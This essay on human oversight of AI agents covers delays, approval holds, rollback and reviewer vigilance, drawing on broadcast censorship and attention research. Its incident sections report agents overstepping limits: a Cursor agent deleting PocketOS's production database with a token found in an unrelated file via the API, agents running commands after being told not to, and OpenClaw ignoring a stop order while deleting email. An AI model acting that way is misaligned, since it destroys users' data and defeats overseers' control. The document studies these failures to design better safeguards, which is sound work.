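When a reviewer undoes an agent's action, the agent's working memory needs correcting too. If the reviewer cancels a hotel booking and the memory still shows it as confirmed, the agent will base its next steps on that booking. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes restoring the agent's memory and its environment to the same earlier point, while keeping a record of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes a similar approach and gives the agent a tool for requesting a return to an earlier state and explaining why.

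*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running and remembering, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. These mechanisms include correcting a stored memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment or deletion. Reversing outside effects was the rarest of the three, although a reviewer who acts too late would need the most help there.

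### Approving a plan before the work starts

A reviewer can also read the agent's plan first and then let it work without interruption. The 200-step task again takes nt + d, with the wait at the beginning, and a rejection wastes only the time the agent spent writing the plan. Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, was developing a planning-only mode in July 2025 after its agent had deleted data from a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also separated test databases from live ones automatically and improved its rollback. Those two changes would help even if a user approved a bad plan, whereas reviewing plans protects users only if they sometimes reject one.

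However, an agent writes its plan before it has the results it needs to choose its later steps. When it meets something unexpected, it must either request another approval, which adds a hold, or improvise. If the reviewer stops it then, its earlier steps have already taken effect. For example, an agent stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system leaves the company with two incomplete systems. The plan should therefore include a way to back out at each stage.

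The agent also has to keep to planning. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the software founder Jer Crane recalls a December 2025 incident with the coding tool Cursor. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how the tool enforced its planning mode.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

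Crane had his own reason to collect such cases. His company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it found that a login didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume on Railway. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held both the live database and the backups.

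The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Monday 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

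With nobody at the screen, a 30-second delay with default release would have postponed the loss of the database by just half a minute. A 15-minute delay would probably have helped only if the system had also sent Crane an alert. He reacted within ten minutes, but presumably because the database was gone, and during a hold it would still have been working normally.

Default hold would have stopped the deletion, but the reviewer would still have needed to know what it would destroy. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A useful approval screen would have had to show that the volume held both the live database and the backups.

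Railway chose instead to add a delay after the request. In a notice dated 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did on the website. This soft delete can work without a reviewer watching. If the system takes the data out of use at once and erases it two days later, people can notice the outage while there is still time to reverse the deletion. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay also had to be on Railway's side because the agent had bypassed the website's safeguards by calling the API directly.

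Grace periods matter more because deletion is so quick. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. At that rate, a person who noticed the first missing file and took ten seconds to press a button would have lost nearly 4,700. Cordon handles such cases by counting the deletions in its private copy and abandoning the task if there are too many.

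### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI installed an update that accidentally included old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. Staff noticed on the morning of 8 July and started to investigate. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours, so the company would have disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m.

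So the harm began some time between the update and the next morning, and staff took at least three hours to switch Grok off after noticing it. Removing the posts took longer. Just after 6 p.m. Pacific time, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI was still removing them.

A delay would have caused little disruption here. One reply to a stranger rarely depends on another, so a five-minute hold would have made each reply five minutes late, without the delays adding up as they do for a coding agent that waits for each result. The faults were also easy to judge, since a reviewer could see without investigating that a chatbot should not call itself "MechaHitler". Because one update had caused them all, somebody reading a small sample of replies through the night could have found a few bad ones and frozen the rest.

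Without that person, the delay would have done almost nothing. It might have postponed the discovery, because xAI credited X's users with helping it find problems quickly, and users can't report replies they haven't seen. A five-minute delay also doesn't help a company that spends several hours investigating while the chatbot keeps posting. Staff would have had to freeze the queue before looking for the cause. Testing the update on a few thousand private replies would probably have been better than either.

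### A stop command that the agent ignored

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction when it condensed its working memory. It then began deleting her email.

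Yue was watching, so the first of the four steps in a catch succeeded. She noticed the fault and judged it correctly. But when she told the agent from her phone to stop, it carried on, and she had to run to its computer "like I was defusing a bomb," as SmarterArticles quotes her.

Even a short delay would have helped in this incident, more clearly than in the other two. With 30 seconds between each deletion and its effect, and a button that worked from her phone, Yue could have saved most or all of the messages. Her order to stop was only another message for the agent to read, like her original instruction. The button would have had to act on the queue directly, just as a radio producer's dump button works without the caller's agreement.

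## Catching a fault before the delay runs out: the broadcast operator's task

Summer Yue saw her email disappearing and knew it was wrong, but she had no working button to stop it. A broadcast operator does, and spends the whole programme deciding whether to press it. Operators still miss faults, and regulators or broadcasters have investigated a few of these cases closely enough to show what went wrong.

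### Two feeds, a rule book and a button

At the US television network Fox in the early 2000s, the operator at a live awards show worked for the Broadcast Standards department, which enforces the network's content rules. He followed both the live programme from the stage and the delayed version that viewers saw five seconds later. When he heard forbidden language in the live version, he had to remove it from the delayed one. *Joint Comments* (2006), which Fox, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo submitted to the FCC, describes such operators as experienced executives with rigorous training in how and when to edit.

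Fox's rule on two particular swearwords left an operator who heard one little to deliberate about. The FCC's *Complaints Regarding Various Television Broadcasts* (2006), an order about four programmes, quotes Fox's policy of generally prohibiting every form of both words at any time of day, even after 10 p.m., when US rules allowed them.

He did have to finish before the delay ended, which gives a time budget of

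t(notice) + t(judge) + t(press) < d

where d is the delay and the clock starts when the fault does. Suppose that noticing takes one second, judging another and pressing half a second. The total of 2.5 seconds fits comfortably into a five-second delay, but the number of misses depends on the slow occasions. If the total averages three seconds and varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second (both assumed figures), a five-second delay is too short for about 2% of faults. If slightly harder judgements raise the average to four seconds, it is too short for 16%. A ten-second delay would nearly eliminate late presses in both cases, although real reaction times include more very slow responses than a bell curve predicts. And if the operator never notices the fault, no delay is long enough.

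A radio dump button doesn't require very precise timing, because the operator can press it as soon as he has decided. With Fox's system in 2003, by Fox's description, the operator had to press "at the precise instant necessary" to catch the word in the delayed version, while still following the live one. Someone who had decided after two seconds would have had to wait another three, remember the word while listening to new speech, and then press within the fraction of a second that the word lasted. People on stage speak two or three words a second, so a press that came one second late would have removed the next few words instead.

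### One operator and five seconds

Fox used this five-second system for the Billboard Music Awards on 9 December 2002. Cher, accepting an award, dismissed her critics with an expletive. By Fox's account, the operator acted too slowly and cut something she said afterwards instead. He had noticed the fault and judged it correctly, but he stopped the wrong item, which resulted in both a miss and a false stop.

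A year later Fox used the same arrangement for the same show. Its staff had also reviewed the script and attended the dress rehearsals. Nicole Richie presented an award with Paris Hilton, and Richie's script included mild words such as "pig crap" and "freaking". Hilton began by reminding Richie that the show was live and that she should watch her language. Richie then replaced the mild words with swearwords in three places. The operator blocked the first, but viewers in the eastern and central United States heard the other two.

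Fox told the FCC that the dialogue lasted 22 seconds. If that covers the whole 59-word exchange, and the two women spoke at an even pace, the timing was roughly as follows.

| Swearword | Richie says it on stage | It reaches the delayed version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 5 s | Blocked |
| Second | 6 s | 11 s | Aired |
| Third | 10 s | 15 s | Aired |

Blocking the sound, unlike dumping, uses up none of the delay, so the operator had a full five seconds for each word. However, he had to block the first word in one version about a second before the second word arrived in the other. Fox called this a "Herculean task" and compared it to watching two programmes at once.

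Fox was defending itself when it wrote that, but the reconstructed timing makes the explanation plausible. It remains unclear whether the operator didn't hear the later words or heard them and pressed too late. The FCC accepted that no delay system is foolproof, but argued that if the task was as hard as Fox said, the company should not have relied on the same delay and editing system that had failed on the same show a year earlier.

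Fox could also have predicted the trouble, because it had bleeped Richie at least nine times in three episodes of *The Simple Life* shown in the days before the awards. The FCC also cited its 1994 ruling against KFMH, a radio station in Muscatine, Iowa, which had put a caller on the air without a delay even though it suspected he had told an offensive joke on the station eight minutes earlier. A caller or agent that has just produced a fault deserves closer attention.

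The FCC ruled that both broadcasts were indecent but proposed no fine. Fox and other broadcasters challenged its policy in court, and the FCC and the United States asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The legal question was whether a single, unrepeated expletive can break the law, so the outcome did not depend on how well the delay had worked.

Viewers further west saw the 2003 show one or three hours after the event, depending on their time zone, and Fox removed the swearwords from both broadcasts. It had removed Cher's expletive from the western broadcasts the year before. Only the delay differed between regions, but Fox presumably knew about the words when it edited them out. The longer delay helped it correct a known fault, which is easier than noticing a new one.

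### Longer delays and more buttons

After the 2003 show, Fox lengthened the delay for live broadcasts and added a second button as a backup. By 2006 it had four buttons for live entertainment and had begun recording some of the riskier performances in advance. Its newer equipment also calculated where to cut the delayed version, so the operator no longer had to wait for the right instant.

These changes address different steps. The longer delay gives an operator more time to judge, and automatic placement of the cut would probably have prevented the mistake with Cher. Additional operators help when one person doesn't notice a fault. If each of four operators notices 75% of faults, and their misses are independent, all four will miss a fault only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). The actual rate is higher, because a mumbled word or a burst of applause affects all of them at once. Four people who can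 each cut the broadcast can also make more false stops. If each wrongly cuts 1% of acceptable items, independently of the others, together they will cut nearly 4%. Four operators also cost about twice as much as two, as Fox estimated for its local stations.

The FCC thought lengthening the delay would make almost no difference to viewers. Broadcast signals already took about three to six seconds to reach a home, depending on the equipment. With an added delay of five to fifteen seconds, viewers would learn who had won about eight to eighteen seconds after the audience in the hall. Of 32 awards shows the FCC considered, only the Academy Awards went out live in every time zone.

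A delay also needs a link between the person who notices a fault and the person with the button to cut it. On 13 December 2004 the CBS programme *The Early Show* interviewed a contestant from the reality show *Survivor*, who used a vulgar word for a rival she thought dishonest. The interviewer, Julie Chen, immediately said on air that she hoped somebody had been ready for that one, and that there was a delay. The word still went out. The FCC eventually decided that it had broken no rule because it came up in a news interview, but Chen had clearly wanted it cut. Ed Harvey at WCAU, by contrast, had his own panic key and could have acted straight away.

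### The song with no expletive in it

The networks warned the FCC that more pressure on operators would lead to more false stops. As evidence, they described a music performance in which an operator cut part of a song because he feared he had heard an expletive. A later review found that the singer had not sworn. The networks did not name the song or the programme, and one example can't establish how common such mistakes are. But it illustrates how false stops can escape notice, since a viewer who hears a gap in a song will probably assume that the singer swore, and only someone with the original recording can find out otherwise.

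An operator who isn't sure what he heard has to weigh two costs. Let p be the probability that the word was a fault, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false stop. Cutting makes sense when the expected cost of letting the word through is the larger one:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false stop, the operator should cut anything with more than a 17% chance of being a fault. Congress had recently raised the maximum fine for indecency tenfold. If that also made a miss ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1 in 51, or about 2%, and a conscientious operator would cut a great many innocent words. One threshold can't serve every item in an agent's output, because the harm from a miss varies. At the letting agency, slight suspicion may be enough to stop a message that could send a tenant's bank details to the wrong person, but a message to the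 plumber about a flooded flat should go out unless the reviewer is fairly sure that something is wrong with it.

The networks argued that such overcautious cutting was inevitable. The FCC replied that an over-zealous operator might occasionally cut acceptable material from an awards show, but that this mattered less than keeping offensive broadcasts off the air. Neither the networks' example nor the FCC's answer includes figures, which makes both positions easier to hold. A longer delay might reduce the disagreement somewhat, because an operator with 30 seconds to spare could listen to a doubtful word again before deciding.

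### Two hours at the BAFTAs

On 22 February 2026 the BBC showed the British film academy's awards, the BAFTAs, with a two-hour delay, compared with Fox's five seconds at the Billboard awards. The BBC also knew beforehand that one guest, the campaigner John Davidson, might shout offensive words involuntarily because he has Tourette syndrome. Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, described the precautions in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Screen Daily, 2026). They included a briefing for the audience, prepared lines for the host, Alan Cumming, and a plan to bleep or edit out the strongest language.

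While the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award, Davidson shouted a racial slur. The editing team, following the live feed in a truck at the venue, did not recognise it. About ten minutes later he shouted the same word during an acceptance speech by the actress Wunmi Mosaku, and the team heard it and cut it immediately. The BBC's complaints unit investigated whether the team had left the first slur in deliberately. According to STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026), the unit believed they had not, because the first slur was "extremely indistinct" and the team had no reason to ignore it when they promptly removed the second.

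The team then had a second chance to catch the first slur. Soon after the slur they had cut, reports reached the truck, including one from BAFTA, that somebody had shouted a racial slur during the ceremony. The editors assumed the reports meant the slur they had already removed. They probably still had more than an hour and a half before the first one aired. A question such as which actors had been on stage might have cleared up the confusion in seconds. Numbering an agent's messages, and having anyone who reports a problem quote the number, can prevent the same confusion.

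Besides listening for faults, the editors had to cut a ceremony of around three hours to fit a two-hour slot, according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026). With a two-hour delay, the broadcast would have begun about an hour before the ceremony ended, so they would still have been editing the last part while viewers watched the first. Nobody has established whether this workload contributed to the miss.

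One of the cuts for length also drew complaints, because it removed the words "Free Palestine" from an acceptance speech by the director Akinola Davies Jr. Some people called this censorship, but the complaints unit concluded that the editors made the cut because they were short of time. Viewers couldn't tell whether the cut was for length or content, just as they can't tell whether a stop is false or correct. Such disputes are easier to settle when the reviewer records a reason for each stop.

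Once the programme had aired, the BBC could still have limited the harm by promptly removing it from iPlayer, its streaming service. Reports of the slur came in soon after the broadcast, but the team at the venue did not think viewers could hear it. The recording stayed online until 11.47 the next morning, more than two hours after the BBC decided to remove it at about 9.30. The complaints unit called the late decision a serious mistake, partly because people who already knew about the slur were more likely to make it out. This suggests that telling operators which word to listen for, and roughly when, would give them a better chance of recognising it in a noisy recording.

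According to a later report by Screen Daily (2026), the BBC's planned changes include clearer routes for raising a problem during live events, effective monitoring of what goes to air, and a reminder to staff about how and when to take programmes off iPlayer. None of the listed changes lengthens the delay. The editors failed to cut the word because they had not heard it. They had ample time to judge and remove it, as they showed when they cut the second slur.

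### The censors at KIIS

*The Kyle & Jackie O Show* was a breakfast programme on the KIIS radio stations in Sydney and Melbourne. The broadcasting regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), had taken action over offensive broadcasts between 2019 and 2022, so the stations' owner, ARN, employed two censors for the show. The censors failed to prevent further breaches, and reaction time had little to do with their failure.

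On 7 June 2024 the programme ran a regular quiz called "Tradie vs Lady". The hosts, Kyle Sandilands and Jackie Henderson, introduced each contestant with a favourite sexual position and a sexual anecdote, then discussed one of the anecdotes at length and in graphic detail. The quiz had usually introduced contestants this way during its run of more than five years. ACMA's *Investigation report no. BI-703 & 705* (2025) concludes that the programme had deliberately sought the material, and that the censors did not appear to have considered the risk beforehand. The censors could have raised the problem days before the broadcast, so the few seconds they had to press a button hardly mattered.

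The stations did not accept that there was a problem, telling ACMA that the programme's core listeners were broad-minded adults who tuned in for provocative talk. ACMA replied that the code required it to apply generally accepted standards, and that 16% of the breakfast audience in Sydney and 19% in Melbourne were aged between 10 and 17. If the censors were applying their employer's standard, they may not have missed anything it prohibited. Joseph Hyder was in a similar position when he knowingly let a caller's accusation go out on WMRC in 1975, but the court took his side.

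ACMA's *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency rules* (2025) reports 12 breaches for the year, despite the additional censors. Only nine concerned decency, and the other three concerned slow or missing replies to complaints. ACMA also counts each station separately, so the 7 June broadcast accounts for two of the nine. The censors therefore let through fewer offensive programmes than the total suggests. But ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said the programme had aired such content "repeatedly and deliberately", which is a harder problem for a censor than an occasional slip.

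KIIS did use its delay on 2 July 2025, when Sandilands, who was broadcasting from home, began discussing a high-profile court case. The station cut him off and played a recorded message saying that somebody had said something inappropriate. *Kyle Sandilands storms off radio show after censor dump* (Gosby, 2025) reports that Sandilands confronted the programme's censor on air when the broadcast resumed. The censor explained that the show's director, Bruno Bouchet, had ordered the dump. Sandilands said he was going home, realised he was already there, and left the programme. ARN called him a passionate broadcaster and said it had followed its processes for complying with the regulations.

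This stop had advantages that a decency cut would have lacked. ARN's lawyers regularly told staff not to mention details of current court cases, so the rule was specific and came from the company itself. The programme was already facing separate contempt proceedings over remarks about another case, and a senior person gave the order. A censor cutting a popular quiz would have had a vaguer rule to rely on and probably less support, against hosts whose ten-year contract was reportedly worth $200 million, according to Mediaweek's *ACMA rules the Kyle & Jackie O Show breached decency code*.

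When Sandilands worked at another Sydney station, 2DAY-FM, the station responded to an earlier decency breach partly by lengthening the delay from 10 to 30 seconds, according to RadioToday's *ACMA finds Kyle breached decency*. It also installed warning lights so that staff could alert the presenters to a problem. Thirty seconds is enough to hear a remark, discuss it and cut it, but neither measure would do much about a segment that the producers had planned and management was willing to defend.

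ACMA came to treat the problem as one of management. In March 2026 it imposed five years of additional licence conditions, including an independent audit of how the company governs its stations. ACMA's *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* (2026) quotes O'Loughlin's view that ARN's managers had been "unwilling or unable" to control what went to air. radioinfo's *ACMA imposes new broadcasting rules for Kyle Sandilands and for Jackie O* reports that the hosts had fallen out on air in February and that neither was broadcasting by mid-March, so the conditions were not immediately tested.

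A company that assigns a reviewer to a profitable agent could create the same difficulty. If the letting agency's owner likes the agent's aggressive letters about late rent, a reviewer who considers them harassment will need a written rule and a senior person who will enforce it. Without those, the reviewer may decide that stopping a letter isn't worth the argument.

### Where the misses occurred

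The misses can be sorted by the four steps of a catch: reaching a reviewer, noticing, judging, and stopping the right item.

| Broadcast | Delay | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard awards, 2002 | 5 seconds | Stopping the right item |
| Billboard awards, 2003 (second and third swearwords) | 5 seconds | Noticing or stopping |
| *The Early Show*, 2004 | Length unknown | Noticing or stopping, by whoever had the button |
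| BAFTAs, 2026 (first slur) | 2 hours | Noticing, then judging what the warnings referred to |
| KIIS quiz, 2024 | Length unknown | Judging, under a standard that the stations disputed |

All of these faults reached a reviewer, because a broadcast is a single stream and all of it passes in front of the operator. With agents, most misses could easily happen because the fault never reaches a reviewer. In OpenAI's Codex snapshot, manual approval would have left 9,280 of 10,000 actions unseen. But stopping the right item should be easier with text than it was for Fox's operator, since a message stays on the screen and can have its own button.

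### Why known cases give no catch rate

At the two Billboard shows and the BAFTAs, the operators caught two of the six faults described above. This rate can't be used to estimate how often operators succeed, because regulators and complaints units examined these programmes after something had got through. The two catches are on record only because each happened within minutes of a miss. The dump at KIIS also made the news for a separate reason, which was that the presenter walked out.

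The bias can be large. Suppose one network has 500 faults in ten years and misses five, while another has ten faults and also misses five. The first catches 99% of its faults and the second catches 50%, but each adds five cases to a regulator's files. Fox told the FCC that its five-second system had worked before Cher's speech. That may well be true, but to calculate a catch rate we would need to know how many faults occurred before the speech and how many the system stopped.

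Complaints can't supply those numbers. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the British regulator had received 129 complaints about the BAFTA broadcast by 2 March. Only two arrived on the day of the broadcast and 80 the day after, when many people would have learned of the slur from the news. In Australia, a single listener's complaint started the investigation into the KIIS programme of 7 June 2024. The number of complaints therefore depends heavily on publicity and on how easily an audience takes offence, and it excludes every fault that an operator stopped.

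Complaints also work poorly as a backup when the broadcaster neglects them. The listener who complained about the June programme got no substantive answer from the Melbourne station until 21 October, after ACMA had asked about it. The Sydney station received seven formal complaints about the show between August and October 2024 and failed to answer six within the required 30 business days, according to ACMA's *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees for complaint-handling breaches* (2026).

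A station's own log of dumps would be more useful, but no broadcaster appears to have published one. Somebody could check each logged dump against the original recording to see whether it was correct. The log would still omit faults that nobody noticed, so a second person would have to look for those in what the station aired, applying the same rules without the time pressure.

This is easier with an AI agent, because the computer can keep every message that it releases or stops. It still takes a lot of reading when faults are rare. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches eight of the ten faults in 10,000 messages, which leaves two among the nearly 10,000 released. A second person who checks a random thousand of the released messages has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two, and will usually conclude, wrongly, that the reviewer missed nothing. To have a 90% chance,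 that person would need to read nearly 7,000.

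## Rare faults, long shifts and falling attention

Reading nearly 7,000 released messages to find two faults is an extreme case of the reviewer's problem, which is that almost everything on the screen is acceptable. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, usually with radar operators, factory inspectors or airport screeners in mind. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and they often miss more as a shift goes on. In 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with a coding agent in which people did far worse than in most earlier studies.

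### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers can miss the same number of faults for different reasons. One can't tell faults from acceptable messages, while the other often suspects a fault but won't stop a message without being nearly certain. Signal detection theory measures these problems separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty messages from acceptable ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling a message faulty. A reviewer who weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false stop is choosing a criterion, which doesn't improve sensitivity.

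Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where h is the share of faults that the reviewer stops and f is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 1% becomes −2.33. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with ten faults, the reviewer stopped 80% of the faults and 1% of the acceptable messages, so d′ is 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.2. On the scale in See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, a d′ between 2.5 and 3.5 means a moderately easy task and one below 1.5 a very difficult one.

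| Reviewer | d′ | Hits | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 3.2 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 3.2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Lower sensitivity, same share of false stops | 2.3 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Counting only misses makes the strict reviewer and the insensitive one look equally bad. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on the vigilance decrement, makes this criticism of much of the research on attention. The difference matters to an employer because a strict reviewer may improve once told that false stops do little harm, whereas an insensitive one needs training, rest or a clearer display.

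Incentives can change people's criterion for reporting a signal. See and three colleagues had people spend 40 minutes watching a screen for lines slightly taller than usual, and varied the points they won or lost for each kind of answer. When the points favoured catching the taller lines over avoiding false alarms, both hits and false alarms went up.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a blank dial on which a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer made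 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. This fall is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

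Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in attention. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone message during the watch. Waiting hurt their performance overall, but they improved sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped them more than the encouragement did. A third group watched a second display, which supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone where they should expect more signals, but this made no difference.

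Later studies of people doing their real jobs, or something close to them, had less uniform results. In a study that See describes, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live picture watched by operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Detection fell over the course of the midnight to 7 a.m. shift, but not over shifts in general. In another study, 42 security camera operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Thirty ships' officers standing four-hour watches in a simulator reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of every watch than at the start.

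### The dispute over the cause

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about how fatigue affects observers. That year, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers demanded more evidence as time passed, while Jane Mackworth and Maurice Taylor found that they became worse at telling signals apart.

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile the results. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when items came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. It did not seem to fall when everything needed for the comparison was presented at once, as with a tone inside a burst of noise. This is a reason to show an agent's reviewer the relevant rule and the user's original request beside each item. However, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental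 conditions found some loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many where Parasuraman's proposal predicted none.

A more recent objection is that many of those losses may be measurement artifacts. If a reviewer makes one false stop in the first hour and none in the second, the counts are too low to show whether the reviewer has become stricter. A drop in hits then looks like a drop in sensitivity, even if the reviewer has only become stricter. Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and, for one group, added other animals as lures to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to the lures alone, people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument and the method, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to rule out sensitivity losses everywhere.

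Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the latest analyses most consistently find a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people take nothing in. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* also found lapses and a bias towards answering "no", but their effects on behaviour were modest and partly cancelled each other out. This is mildly encouraging for people who review text, because their task also depends more on thinking than on spotting a flicker.

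How much a lapse in attention matters depends on the delay. If a reviewer of live speech stops paying attention for ten seconds and the delay is seven, some of the speech goes out unreviewed. A reviewer of messages with a two-minute delay can catch up after the same lapse if the queue is short.

### Why people miss rare faults

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

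Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, so a momentary lapse in attention was enough to miss it. In screening, the picture stays up until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Wolfe's participants could have kept looking, but many stopped too soon. Someone reviewing an agent's emails is in much the same position.

When targets are rare, people decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, and they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also need stronger evidence before they call something a target, which leads to fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Some of this is sensible. If one message in a thousand is a fault, most messages that look slightly odd are fine, and a reviewer who stopped all of them would raise mostly false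 alarms.

Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that studies have found it in both radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. The baggage figure is harder to interpret, because covert airport tests often involve people trying hard to conceal something. At Newark in 2006, for example, screeners failed 20 of 22 tests, but in some of them the agents had taped the weapon to their bodies or hidden it under a bandage.

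So as an agent improves, its reviewer may well get worse at catching faults. The improvement is usually still worth having. By Wolfe's figures, a reviewer would miss 350 faults in 10,000 items if 50% were faulty, and 30 if 1% were. But the owner of an agent that rarely errs should expect less protection from the reviewer than tests with many faults suggest.

### Breaks, rotation and second observers

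Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the decline over time. In a factory study by Colquhoun that See describes, inspectors looked for defects at a pace set by a machine. Those who worked for an hour without stopping missed an average of 44.1 defects in the second half hour, compared with 9.9 for those who took a five-minute break after the first half hour. In another experiment, army trainees watched a ring of 20 lights for 90 minutes and reported when one failed to come on in its turn. Their detection stayed high throughout when they had ten minutes' rest after every 30.

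Very short breaks are less reliable. When people took one-minute breaks 20 and 30 minutes into a 40-minute watch, only the first break helped. See concludes that switching to a different task about every 30 minutes also works, so a reviewer at the letting agency could spend alternate half hours returning tenants' calls. Half an hour is a reasonable starting point, but *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes much of the evidence on how long to work without a break as contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ.

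A second observer also helps, especially one who works separately. In a 40-minute test with a simulated air traffic display, pairs who sat apart and did not talk found 25% more potential collisions than people working alone, though brain activity measurements suggested that each of them also worked harder. In an older experiment, pairs watching together caught more than individuals did, but adding a third person helped little, and three people in separate booths caught more than three sharing a screen. These results support Fox's decision to employ several operators with buttons, provided they don't all wait for the most senior one to react.

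Night work is a further problem for agents that run at any hour. See cites several studies in which the night shift was the worst for inspection and monitoring, in line with the NORAD result. Caffeine helps to some extent: in one three-hour simulation of sentry duty, a 200-milligram tablet prevented the decline altogether. (A faint smell of peppermint, which had improved detection in the laboratory, did nothing for soldiers on a similar task.)

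### Planting faults for the reviewer to find

None of this directly addresses rarity, which affects a rested reviewer too. Researchers have tried many remedies for the prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when an eye tracker showed people which areas they had not yet looked at and when people saw each picture in two halves. Filming people improved detection overall but left the effect in place.

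Making people wait before they could answer did not fix the problem either. This suggests that a longer delay before review won't by itself make reviewers read more carefully.

The prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, whether or not a target was present. But someone still has to decide whether the chosen item is a target, and when another team added that step, the effect returned.

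The most promising remedy is to make faults less rare by planting some. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among misshapen Ls. In 250 ordinary trials, 10% of the displays contained a T, and the students were not told whether they were right. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed below about 2%. A block of extra trials in the middle, half of them with a T, worked equally well.

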